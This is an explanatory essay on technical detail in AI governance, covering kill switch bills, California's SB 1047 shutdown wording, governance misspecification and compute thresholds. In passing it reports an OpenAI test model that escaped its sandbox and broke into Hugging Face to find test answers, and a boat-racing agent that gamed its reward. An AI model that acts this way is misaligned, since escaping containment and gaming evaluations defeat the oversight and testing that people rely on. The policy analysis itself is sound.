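# Involving policymakers and the public in technical AI safety questions, and why detail matters in AI governance

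## What is a technical question in AI policy?

AI policy consists of the rules, institutions and commitments that governments and companies use to try to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Much of it concerns frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Rules for these models depend on choices that most people would call technical, such as which models a rule covers, what a company has to test, and what has to happen when a test goes badly. The same one-line demand can become very different laws depending on how lawmakers make these choices.

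### How a model is made, and who makes the rules

A model is a large file of numbers, called weights, that together determine its output for any input. A developer starts with random weights and runs the model on enormous quantities of text, code and images, while software adjusts the weights to make the model better at predicting what comes next. This first stage of training uses thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The developer then makes the model useful by training it on good answers, on people's ratings, and on tasks whose results a computer can check. Training a finished model further on new data is called fine-tuning, and outsiders can do it too if they have the weights.

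Developers release models in two main ways. With a hosted or closed model, the developer keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents, and customers send requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run, copy and alter the model. In both cases, running the trained model to get outputs is called inference. A company can also use a model internally for months without releasing it.

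An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network or whether it obeys an instruction to stop. Red-teaming is a common kind of evaluation in which the testers act as adversaries. A safeguard is anything that makes harm less likely or less severe, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its outputs, protecting its weights from theft, or keeping the ability to switch the model off.

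Rules come from legislatures, which pass statutes, and from agencies, which use powers granted by statute to write and enforce binding rules. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, publish detailed specifications that bind nobody until a law or a contract refers to them. Companies write policies for themselves and sign voluntary commitments. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary measures such as internal and external safety auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026).

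### One demand, worked down to the details

Few people would object to the sentence "Developers must be able to shut down their most powerful models." On July 23, 2026, two members of the US House, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, introduced a bill that would require nearly the same thing, the ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down" (Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that a model under test had escaped its sealed environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to the test. *AI is already too powerful* (Lieu, 2026) cites polling in which 86% of voters supported requiring companies to keep a shutdown capability. But those voters were supporting a general principle, and many different laws would fit it.

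One technical question is which models a policy should cover. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposal for handling dangerous models after release, borrows a definition of frontier AI based on whether there is good reason to think a model could seriously endanger the public. It also repeats a warning from the definition's source that binding regulation would need something much more precise. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) uses dollar thresholds. A system counts if the computing power that went into it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company counts if it offers such a system to others and took in at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular system, a brand-new model from the world's biggest developer would not be covered, because it had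 no revenue last year. If it means large AI systems in general, the model would be covered. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to revise both definitions within 90 days and every year after that, which might resolve the ambiguity if someone notices it.

The bill also leaves unclear what has to stop. A company must be able to halt inference, cut off user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and "shut down" the technology. The bill doesn't define "shut down", and the list doesn't include halting training. That omission looks deliberate. In an interview reported in Congressman Ted Lieu's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), Lieu said that the bill would not slow down how companies build models and would apply once a model is complete. Even for a complete model, "shut down" could mean several things. O'Brien and colleagues use "model shutdown"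 for anything from withdrawing a product to destroying the model. Under the bill, a company that receives an emergency order must preserve the weights, so it can't destroy the model, and the model can be restored later.

Copies make a model harder to stop. A developer can stop the copies on its own servers, and it can stop copies on a partner's servers if the contract allows it and the partner cooperates. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot stop the copies they run, and O'Brien and colleagues call restrictions on such models "largely unenforceable." Lieu concedes that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, which he calls "a difficult problem" because people can change whatever they like in a model they have downloaded.

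Who gives the order? The Secretary of Homeland Security does, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Here the public case for the bill and its text diverge. Lieu describes a power to act against a model that "poses a catastrophic risk." Under the text the Secretary must first determine that a covered incident *has occurred*. Any of these would qualify:

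- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down;
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- a system's concealment of its capabilities, intentions or actions from monitoring;
- a "loss-of-control scenario," in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

That last item sets no minimum level of damage, so an order could come well before a catastrophe, and perhaps also after a trivial malfunction. All of the items exclude events inside red-teaming or other structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside such a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue either way about whether a model that escapes from a test is still "in" the test.

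The company has 15 days to report an incident. After an order, it must confirm "as soon as practicable" that it has complied, with no limit in hours. It can ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order stays in force in the meantime. By Lieu's account, the escaped OpenAI model executed tens of thousands of actions, which suggests how much a model could do in 15 days.

After a company confirms that it has carried out an order, the department must verify compliance through an audit, an on-site inspection, forensic work or telemetry (data that machines automatically send about their own operation). The bill does not require a shutdown rehearsal beforehand. The department could add that requirement by rule, but if it did not, a switch might not be fully tested until an emergency.

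A missed technical detail can make a policy affect more people than intended. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export-control law to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), summarizing an article by Alan Rozenshtein, reports that Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so everyone lost access. The order's reach therefore depended on a mundane technical detail, the information contained in account records.

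### How California rewrote "full shutdown"

California's legislators had worked through much of this two years earlier. SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to have a "full shutdown" capability before they began training a very large model. The definition of "full shutdown" had gone through at least four versions by the time Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

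| Version (2024) | What a full shutdown had to stop |
|---|---|
| April 8 | The model and all copies and derivatives, on every computer in the hands of "a person" |
| June 5 | The same, but only on computers in the hands of the original developer or the operator of a computing cluster, with an exception for some licensed copies |
| June 18, committee amendments | *Any* of: training; the model; derivatives that the developer controls |
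| August, as passed | *All* of: training; the model and its derivatives, where the developer controls them |

The April wording of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) does not limit who the "person" is. Programmers who publish or build on open models could read it as requiring developers to be able to control copies on strangers' machines. In June the California Legislature tried to fix this with an exception for copies under licenses that the licensor neither grants case by case nor negotiates separately. Typical open-source licenses fit that description, but readers have to work through the wording carefully to see this.

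The California Chamber of Commerce called the exception hard to interpret and insufficient. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which handled the bill next, agreed that the wording needed work and gave its reasoning in its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024). Under the committee's wording, a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trains or runs a model instead of the model itself. Making this change requires some idea of what a model is, because a developer can cut the power to its own machines, but a model is a file of numbers, and people who are free to edit the file can remove any switch built into it.

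The committee's draft was also flawed. It defined full shutdown as stopping "any" of the listed things, so a developer might have argued that the ability to halt training was enough. In the final text, the California Legislature replaced "any" with "all" and told developers to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. The California bill therefore covers training runs, which Lieu and Moran's bill leaves out. As their sponsors came to understand them, both bills cover only what the developer controls.

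### Facts, values and the authority of experts

The Chamber of Commerce's objection to SB 1047 combined two claims. The first was a correct claim about how software works: developers cannot control what others do with a model once they have downloaded it. The second, that liability should rest with the user who intended harm, was a claim about fairness, which no discovery about software could establish. The committee accepted the first claim and could still hold developers responsible for every copy within their control.

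Most questions in the shutdown example can likewise be split into a technical part and a value judgment. Engineers can find out how long it takes to withdraw a model from service and move a hospital that depends on it to a backup, but whether the hospital's patients should accept an hour's disruption so that everyone else runs a slightly smaller risk is a value judgment. So is deciding how often a model would have to break into a test network to be too dangerous, although an evaluation can measure how often it does. Lieu and Moran set their damage figure at $100 million, while SB 1047 used $500 million in its definition of critical harm, and no experiment would show which figure is right.

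Experts have special authority over the factual part because they have training and evidence that other people lack, and because others can check their claims against what happens. They have no comparable advantage in judging how much risk is acceptable or who should bear it. An engineer may have wise views on this and is free to argue for them, but her tolerance for danger does not count for more than that of the people who live with the result.

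The line between technical questions and value questions is blurry, partly because value judgments enter the factual work itself. Before an evaluator can report that a shutdown mechanism is reliable, she has to decide how many successful trials are enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Philosophers of science call this problem inductive risk. Although her finding is still not a matter of taste, she should state the standard of proof along with the result so that others can dispute that standard.

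Many factual questions about AI policy are not questions about AI. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, doubts that the government could use a kill switch quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He also warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety," in which companies meet the legal minimum and stop competing to exceed it. These are predictions about how agencies and companies behave, so a scholar of regulation might be better qualified to assess them than a machine-learning researcher.

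In practice, people have to go back and forth between the two parts. In *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, a talk to researchers and policy people, Bucknall describes a "ladder of concreteness" that runs from aims and principles through regulation to standards, with more technical input needed at each step. His example is the rule for counting the computing power that goes into a model. Experts draw up several ways of counting. Policymakers look at which models each would cover, realize that they wanted to cover only a handful, and ask the experts to try again. Neither side could have written the rule alone, since the policymakers did not know what their aim implied until they saw the options.

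### Technical AI governance

The work that experts do in such exchanges is called technical AI governance, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2024) defines as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI." Governance here means the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI. Research that directly makes models safer falls outside the definition unless it also supports governance. For example, teaching a model not to resist being switched off would be safety research, while working out how an inspector can tell that a company has switched it off would be technical AI governance.

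Reuel and colleagues say the field has three functions. It can identify where intervention is needed. Someone who tracks progress in video generation, for example, can warn of deepfakes before they are widespread. It can inform decisions by helping policymakers compare options, such as registration and disclosure, when the better choice depends on technical details. It can also improve the options by providing ways to enforce rules or comply with them. For instance, better methods for testing a model without access to its weights would let outside auditors do more.

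"Open Problems in Technical AI Governance" sorts the problems into a grid. One side lists what a policy might act on: data, computing hardware, models and deployment. The other lists what a government or an auditor might need to be able to do, including assessing a system, getting access to it and verifying a company's claims about it. Nobody yet knows how to do much of this well. The paper's standard example is watermarking, which means hiding a machine-readable signal in AI-generated content. Policymakers in several countries took up the idea before it was clear whether existing methods could do what they wanted. Bucknall adds that the purpose of watermarking text was not even obvious, since anyone can reword a paragraph.

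Reuel and colleagues warn against relying on technical fixes for problems that are social and often normative. They also point out that some of the tools conflict with each other or can be misused. Broad outside access to a model can make it harder to secure. Chips that report on their own use could give a government its first clear view of the largest private training runs, but could also let it spy on people who use the same hardware for legitimate purposes.

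## Why does AI policy stay abstract, and what does that cost?

Many AI policies never reach the level of detail at which California's legislators argued over "any" and "all." They call for companies to test their systems appropriately, be transparent or take reasonable care, but don't specify what would be enough. Some of this vagueness comes from carelessness, but it is also useful to the people who write the policies.

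### What general wording is good for

Legislators need votes, and broad wording can win support from people who would disagree about anything more precise. Almost everybody wants hiring software to be fair, for example, but researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible, as Curl and Rozenshtein note in *Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer for lawmakers. Suppose a larger share of one group of applicants has the required qualification than of another. The software can select the same share of both groups, or it can give equally qualified people the same chance whichever group they belong to, but it can't do both unless it ignores the qualification. A legislature that wrote one of these definitions into law would lose the support of people who wanted the other. Both camps can vote for a law like Colorado's from 2024, which requires developers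 of high-risk systems to use "reasonable care" against algorithmic discrimination.

Drafters are also short of time and expertise. Curl and Rozenshtein count more than 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025, nearly twice as many as the year before, and almost 150 of the 2025 bills became law. The drafters of most of these bills probably didn't work out how an inspector would measure what the bill demands. AI technology also changes quickly, so a number in a statute can be outdated within a year, while a word like "appropriate" still applies. This last reason is a good one, and lawyers have long defended flexible standards on similar grounds.

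Vague duties can suit the companies that have to meet them when nobody enforces them, because a company then risks almost nothing by agreeing. Once fines are attached, the vagueness becomes a legal risk. In the fight over SB 1047, for example, the California Chamber of Commerce complained about wording it found too hard to interpret. So one would expect companies to like general language in voluntary commitments and to ask for precision once a regulator can punish them.

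### The ethics principles of 2016 to 2020

Voluntary commitments flourished in the late 2010s, when companies, governments and professional bodies published many statements of AI ethics. In their survey *Artificial Intelligence*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 such statements, 88% of them published after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18. Transparency appeared in 73 of the documents and justice or fairness in 68, but no principle appeared in all of them.

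The documents agreed less than these counts suggest. On transparency, Jobin and colleagues found that some wanted developers to disclose source code, while others wanted them to disclose their use of data, a system's limitations or even the money invested in it. Proposals for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profits, while proposals for technical solutions came mostly from the private sector. A technical solution may leave the company to check itself, without the outside inspection that an audit provides.

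Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, argued that AI ethics principles were vague because the coalition behind them was so broad. With so many interests to satisfy, it settled on words like "fair" and "dignity," which developers could interpret "as they see fit." Medical ethics also rests on a few broad principles, but doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a long professional history, tested ways of turning principles into practice, and boards that can take away a license. Mittelstadt found that AI developers had none of these, which weakens defenders' comparison of AI principles to medical ethics.

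The evidence on ethical codes in general supports him. He cites a study in which the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students, and a meta-analysis in which simply having a code had no discernible effect on unethical behavior. Codes had a discernible effect only where organizations had made them part of their culture and actively enforced them.

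Principles have some use. *From What to How* (2019), a review of tools for putting AI ethics into practice, describes a large gap between principles and practice but also suggests that people would find it harder to design systems together without a common framework. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) proposes that a company's internal auditors use its principles as a "North Star" and check systems against them before release. The auditors would still have to do the work the principles postponed, such as turning "fairness" into something they can check. It is less clear whether the principles also postponed regulation. Mittelstadt thought they gave policymakers a reason not to regulate, but the European Commission proposed the AI Act only two years after its expert group published ethics guidelines in 2019.

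### The argument for detail

The case for settling technical details, and for paying attention to who settles them, can be put in three steps:

1. A rule changes behavior only through things that someone can observe and enforce.
2. Abstract wording does not choose those things, so someone has to choose them later.
3. Whoever chooses them largely decides what the rule does, often where the public cannot see.

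If all this is right, people who care about a rule's effect should care about its technical details, even if they find them dull.

Rules mostly work through what people can observe. This is true even of American antitrust law, although the Sherman Act of 1890, which is still in force, simply declares contracts "in restraint of trade" illegal. Judges have had to decide, case by case, what evidence shows that a contract restrains trade. Vague rules can also deter, since a company that doesn't know exactly what is prohibited may be more cautious. But that works only if the company expects someone to eventually decide what the rule prohibits and punish violations, which nobody expected with the ethics principles.

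Abstract wording leaves choices for later almost by definition, but detailed wording also leaves some open. Lieu and Moran's kill switch bill, for example, defines covered systems by dollar amounts but doesn't define "shut down." Legislators can guide whoever decides later by stating a rule's purpose in its text, although there is little evidence on how well such statements work.

The claim about who decides, and whether anyone is watching, is the weakest of the three. A judge publishes her reasons, and a US agency normally has to publish a proposed rule and invite comments, but an engineer who decides what "appropriate testing" means at her company may write only an internal memo. Vague wording therefore hides the later decision only when it leaves that decision to someone who works in private. The details of a statute can also be settled in private, since lobbyists can agree on the wording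 before legislators see it. The argument supports making these choices where others can see and dispute them, which may or may not require a longer law.

### How a precise rule can fail

Even a very specific rule can have the wrong effect. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, explains one way this happens, using an idea from AI safety research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI system to play a boat-racing game. They wanted it to win the race, and they rewarded it for points as a proxy for winning, assuming it would have to race to score well. Instead, it learned to steer in tight circles and collect the same power-ups over and over, crashing into other boats, occasionally catching fire, and never finishing the race.

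Laws also have a purpose, a proxy and a real effect, and governance misspecification occurs when a legal rule's proxy does not serve its purpose. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer used a speed limit to show why lawmakers still rely on imperfect proxies. A 55-mile-per-hour limit is meant to make driving safe, but it is over-inclusive because it forbids a careful driver to do 60 on an empty road, and under-inclusive because it lets a reckless one do 50 in thick fog. "Drive safely" would fit the purpose perfectly, but drivers and police would argue about every case. A number that everyone can read off a dial may well do more for safety, so a rule that gets some cases wrong is tolerable as long as it serves its purpose overall.

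Laws sometimes use a proxy that fits badly from the start. In 2011, Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars and defined them so broadly that cars with automatic collision avoidance counted. The legislature had to replace the law to avoid effectively banning most new models. Other proxies work at first but become outdated. In 1991, the US government restricted exports of supercomputers, which it defined as machines that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers kept catching up, and by the end of 2000 the government had raised the limit to 85 billion. By then buyers could link cheap machines into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, but the government kept this kind of limit until 2006. AI laws that rely on training compute risk becoming outdated in a similar way.

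### "In orbit"

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 obliged the United States, the Soviet Union and its other parties "not to place in orbit around the Earth any objects carrying nuclear weapons." It came into force on October 10. On November 3, the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters about Soviet test flights that seemed to be part of developing a Fractional Orbital Bombardment System, or FOBS (*News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*, 1967). A rocket would send a nuclear warhead onto an orbital path, and the warhead would brake and fall on its target before it had circled the Earth once. American radars could detect an ordinary ballistic missile in good time because it flies in a high arc, but a FOBS warhead could fly lower and come from a direction they did not watch.

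McNamara said that the weapon did not violate the treaty because it would not complete an orbit. But the treaty does not define "in orbit". To a physicist, a satellite is in orbit as soon as it is moving fast enough, in the right direction, to keep circling, so a warhead on such a path would arguably be in orbit until it braked. The Space Review describes a related Soviet idea, a multiple-orbit system whose warheads would go around at least once before they came down. On McNamara's reading, the treaty would have banned that system and allowed FOBS, even if both dropped the same bomb on the same city and the only difference was that the multiple-orbit system took an hour or so longer.

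*The Governance Misspecification Problem* counts the treaty among rules that worked at first but that technology later overtook. The dates don't fit this account well. According to Time's *Defense The Space Bomb*, a report on the announcement, American analysts had tracked eleven of these launches since September 17, 1966, and had suspected a new weapon from the start. Governments did not sign the treaty until January 1967. The negotiators may not have connected the tests with the treaty's wording, or they may have accepted a narrow ban because they could not get a broader one.

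Opinions differed on how much the gap mattered. *SOVIET ORBITAL BOMB Pressure Expected For U.S. Defence*, a newspaper report from the same month, says that McNamara called the weapon less accurate than a ballistic missile, but that many key members of Congress privately did not share his calm. The United States extended its early-warning systems until they could detect FOBS. It took twelve years, until 1979, for the Soviet Union to agree to a ban that named "fractional orbital missiles."

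### What is a digital musical recording?

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 ended a dispute of almost twenty years over copying music at home. Record companies had put up with cassettes, which lose quality with each generation of copying, but digital copies, and copies of those copies, are as good as the original. In the late 1980s, the threat of lawsuits kept digital audio tape recorders out of most American shops, and in 1990 music publishers sued Sony. *The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992* (Hull, 2002) describes how hardware makers, record companies, music publishers, songwriters and performers negotiated a compromise among themselves and took it to Congress, which passed it about a year later.

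Under the deal, nobody could sue consumers for noncommercial home copying. In return, makers of digital recorders had to pay a royalty of 2% of the wholesale price, with a minimum of $1 per machine, and makers of blank digital media had to pay 3%. Every recorder also had to contain a system that allowed copies of an original but blocked copies of copies. Hull calls the Act "extremely detailed" and attributes the detail to the bargaining behind it.

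These duties applied to a "digital audio recording device," defined as a device that could copy a "digital musical recording." A digital musical recording was an object, such as a compact disc or tape, that contained only sounds and material incidental to them. An object that also held computer programs did not count.

In 1998, Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a portable player about the size of a cassette that held an hour of music as MP3 files. The record companies sued under the Audio Home Recording Act because Diamond paid no royalties and the Rio had no copy-control system. But the Rio could copy files only from a personal computer's hard drive. Because a hard drive also contains programs, it was not a digital musical recording under the Act, and so the Rio was not a digital audio recording device. The trial court had rejected this reading because it "would effectively eviscerate"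 the Act by letting any manufacturer avoid it by passing the music through a computer first. The appeals court accepted the reading anyway. "While this may be true," O'Scannlain (1999) wrote in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, the Act "seems to have been expressly designed to create this loophole."

*The Governance Misspecification Problem* blames overconfidence. Congress wrongly assumed that digital tape would become a household product and wrote the law around it. That is surely part of the explanation, but a footnote in O'Scannlain's opinion records another, which Diamond backed with a sworn statement from a participant in the negotiations. On this account, the industries had agreed to leave computers out because the computer industry would otherwise have fought the bill. If so, the drafters understood the technology well enough and left the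 gap to get the law passed.

The Act's purpose is also unclear. If it was meant to control digital copying and pay musicians for it, the Rio case was a disaster. O'Scannlain thought its main purpose was to protect people's right to copy music for their own use, and concluded that the Rio served that purpose. The title of the statute, Congress' *Audio Home Recording Act of 1992* (1992), mentions royalties, copy controls and a ban on certain lawsuits, which gives both readings some support. We can't call a rule misspecified without knowing what it was meant to do, and a law that rivals have bargained over may have no single purpose. Hull also did not think the Act was finished, arguing in 2002 that home digital recorders were finally catching on and that the royalties could still become significant.

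The Act suggests that more detail is not always better. Its drafters settled almost everything in advance, including dollar amounts, and the details came out of negotiations that, going by Hull's list of the parties, did not include consumers. The Act also provided no way to change its definitions without going back to Congress. By comparison, the US Commerce Department moved fast when Nvidia redesigned its AI chips to fall just outside the export controls of October 2022. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, promised to control any such redesign "the very next day," but the department took about a year to announce the new rule, although it then waived the usual 30-day wait before the rule took effect.

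### Rules that rely on tools nobody has

The Rio's makers could point to a definition that didn't cover their product. A different problem arises when a rule clearly covers a product but nobody has the tools to carry it out. *Position* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) compared what researchers could do with what was called for in the EU's AI Act, two American documents (the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked) and two Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and synthetic media. It found gaps in every part of an AI system that it examined.

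| Part of the system | Example of a demand | What was missing in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Data sets with suitable statistical properties and attention to bias (EU) | An agreed way to turn fairness into a technical requirement |
| Compute | Notice to the authorities of very large training runs (EU, US) | A method to verify whether someone is training a large model |
| Models | Tests for serious risks, with documented or reported results (EU, US) | Any tests at all for many risks, and confidence in the existing ones |
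| Outputs | Techniques to label and detect AI-generated content (US) | Dependable detection of content without a watermark |

The Chinese rules also required recommendation services to stop the spread of "negative information," although no known method could guarantee that a model would follow chosen values.

Some of these gaps are more serious than others. A company can easily report a large training run, as Reuel and colleagues acknowledge, but the government can't catch a company that doesn't. On synthetic content, the American order asked agencies to support the development of better techniques, which is sensible when they don't yet exist. The EU's testing duty is more troubling because it requires developers to use protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art," so where the state of the art is poor, a developer can comply with poor tests.

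Testing was still unreliable in 2026. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face in July was looking for the answers to its test. If it had found and submitted them, its score would have been a poor measure of the ability being tested. A rule that only requires a company to run a test and report the score would not have exposed this. The rule would also have to require someone to check how the model got the score.

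Tracing AI-generated content has come further. In *AI Governance at the Frontier*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Narayanan, Ji and colleagues (2025) count watermarking and records of a file's origin among the easiest techniques to put into practice, because tools already exist. They add that researchers still dispute how well these tools hold up. California's AI Transparency Act still requires developers of generative models to make both available, as Curl and Rozenshtein report. Such a law can help trace content when developers comply and users leave the mark in place. It does nothing about models that add no mark, and Reuel and colleagues had found unmarked content hard to detect in every medium.

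A rule that requires a tool that doesn't exist may prompt someone to build it, but the rule can do harm until then. Reuel and colleagues warn that badly designed requirements could burden researchers and small companies, to the advantage of large ones, without making products safer.

### Checking a proposal's assumptions

A policymaker can look for this kind of trouble before a proposal becomes law. The CSET report sets out a method that requires no mathematics. The reader begins by writing down why the proposal wants to govern AI, what it would govern, who would do it and how. She then asks what would have to be true for the proposal to work:

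- Which risks matter, and who should have the main responsibility for oversight?
- Do the people and organizations with tasks under the proposal exist, and are they able to do them?
- Would the proposed tools achieve the proposal's aims?

Narayanan and colleagues tried the method on five American proposals from 2023 and 2024: OpenAI's account of how it handles frontier risks, a "zero trust" plan from three advocacy groups, a paper by 24 scholars on frontier regulation, SB 1047, and a framework from four US senators. Four of the five assumed that government had enough skilled people for technical jobs such as setting standards, four assumed that there were independent auditors with the capacity and access to examine AI systems, and four assumed that developers could turn high-level guidance into practice. All three assumptions were doubtful. For example, the report cites research that found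 auditors lacked independence and standards were badly scoped.

The five proposals agreed much more about processes than about techniques. All of them relied on risk-management frameworks or standards, on information sharing between developers, users and government, and on disclosures by companies. Most of the specific techniques, such as watermarking, preventing the theft of models and monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power, were backed by only two or three. This is useful for legislators to know, because money spent on training auditors or on a common format for reporting incidents would support several of the rival proposals, whichever of them passed.

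The method can also show where a proposal depends on something fragile. OpenAI's document gave part of the work to its Superalignment team, which the company has since disbanded. SB 1047 was the only one of the five that relied on developers being able to shut down a model completely, although its final text required this only for copies the developer controlled. Narayanan and colleagues do not judge which proposals are good, and they caution that leaving a point out of a proposal does not necessarily mean disagreeing with it. Five proposals are too few to represent the debate, and the researchers had to interpret what each one assumed.

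The same questions apply to Lieu and Moran's later kill switch bill. The bill assumes that the Department of Homeland Security will learn of a dangerous incident in time to act, that a company can find every running copy of its model, and that inspectors can confirm that the copies have stopped. A gap that Reuel and colleagues found in 2024 casts doubt on the last assumption. If the government cannot detect a large undisclosed training run, it may also struggle to detect a copy of a model that a company has secretly left running in another data center.

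## How does the choice of measure decide which AI models a rule covers?

Lieu and Moran's kill switch bill picks out AI systems partly by what their computing power would cost in dollars. Most other laws on frontier models count arithmetic operations instead. Under the EU's AI Act, the authorities presume that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) to train it. The developer then has extra duties, such as testing for serious risks and reporting incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the frontier-model laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed. California and New York set their threshold at 10^26 operations. A model just below a threshold may be as capable as one just above it, but its developer doesn't have the duties that the threshold triggers.

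### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. For a language model, engineers estimate the total with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, mostly its weights, and a token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 is the approximate number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters once the right answer is known takes about four more.

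Suppose a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on the same text would use an estimated 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is above the EU's threshold, but the model would need more than five times as much compute to reach California's.

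This count covers only pretraining, the stage in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the software strengthens whatever led to good answers. If the developer of the smaller model spends another 5 × 10^24 FLOP on reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.13 × 10^25, which puts the model over the EU's threshold if the law counts reinforcement learning.

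The EU and California both count computation beyond the original training run. The AI Act refers to a model's cumulative computation. Under its preamble, this includes computation used to enhance the model's abilities before release, such as by fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. California's SB 53 of 2025 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications."

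The total also depends on which operations are counted as reinforcement learning. Generating an answer takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and training on it takes about six. If the model generates four answers for every one it is trained on, generation accounts for eight of every 14 operations. A developer who left generation out would report 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning instead of 5 × 10^24, which would bring the model's total to 8.4 × 10^24, back below the EU's threshold. The AI Act's mention of synthetic data suggests that generation counts, but a regulator would need to know about this step to ask whether a developer had included it.

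An analyst can also get the number of parameters wrong. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts," which use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. If a model uses an eighth of its parameters for each token, taking the total from the file size would overestimate the compute eightfold.

### What compute has going for it

Developers know how much compute a model's training will use before it starts, because they have to reserve the chips and so choose the model's size and the amount of text in advance. A legal duty can therefore begin before a dangerous model exists. The AI Act, for example, requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, even if training is still under way.

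An inspector can check a developer's reported training compute against its hardware. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for training, performs about 10^15 operations per second at a common level of precision, and a well-run training job might achieve 40% of that. At this rate, 25,000 chips perform 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26 in about 116 days. The company's logs and electricity bills should roughly match this estimate. Nobody has an equally firm way to settle a dispute about how well a model can plan a cyberattack.

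But the inspector needs the company's records, and outsiders who lack them can be far off. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that the company had used less than 10^26 FLOP for most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had pushed the frontier. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, that the figure includes reinforcement learning. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov, who had been estimating the size of Claude models from hardware and prices, revised his guesses for the Opus 4 series. He had assumed 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per parameter, which gives about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. His new guess of 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter gives about 7 × 10^25. That revision moves his estimate for the models from well over California's line to under it.

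### What the count misses

McCandlish's disclosure is also the best recent evidence against compute thresholds. President Biden's 2023 executive order set a threshold of 10^26 operations when no known model had reached that level. The threshold was meant to cover the strongest models of the next generation. In 2025, Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The company added that future models would be much bigger, but most of the models it released in 2026 were still below the threshold.

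The main reason is that developers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. Anthropic's co-founder Tom Brown described these gains to investors as "compute multipliers," according to Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de Anthropic dijo que un gráfico de su salida* (2026). A multiplier of 4 means that a developer can train the same model with a quarter of the compute, and successive multipliers compound. A model that once needed 10^26 FLOP therefore needs 2.5 × 10^25 after one such gain and about 6 × 10^24 after another. That is below even the EU's threshold, so the law no longer covers the model even though it is just as dangerous as before.

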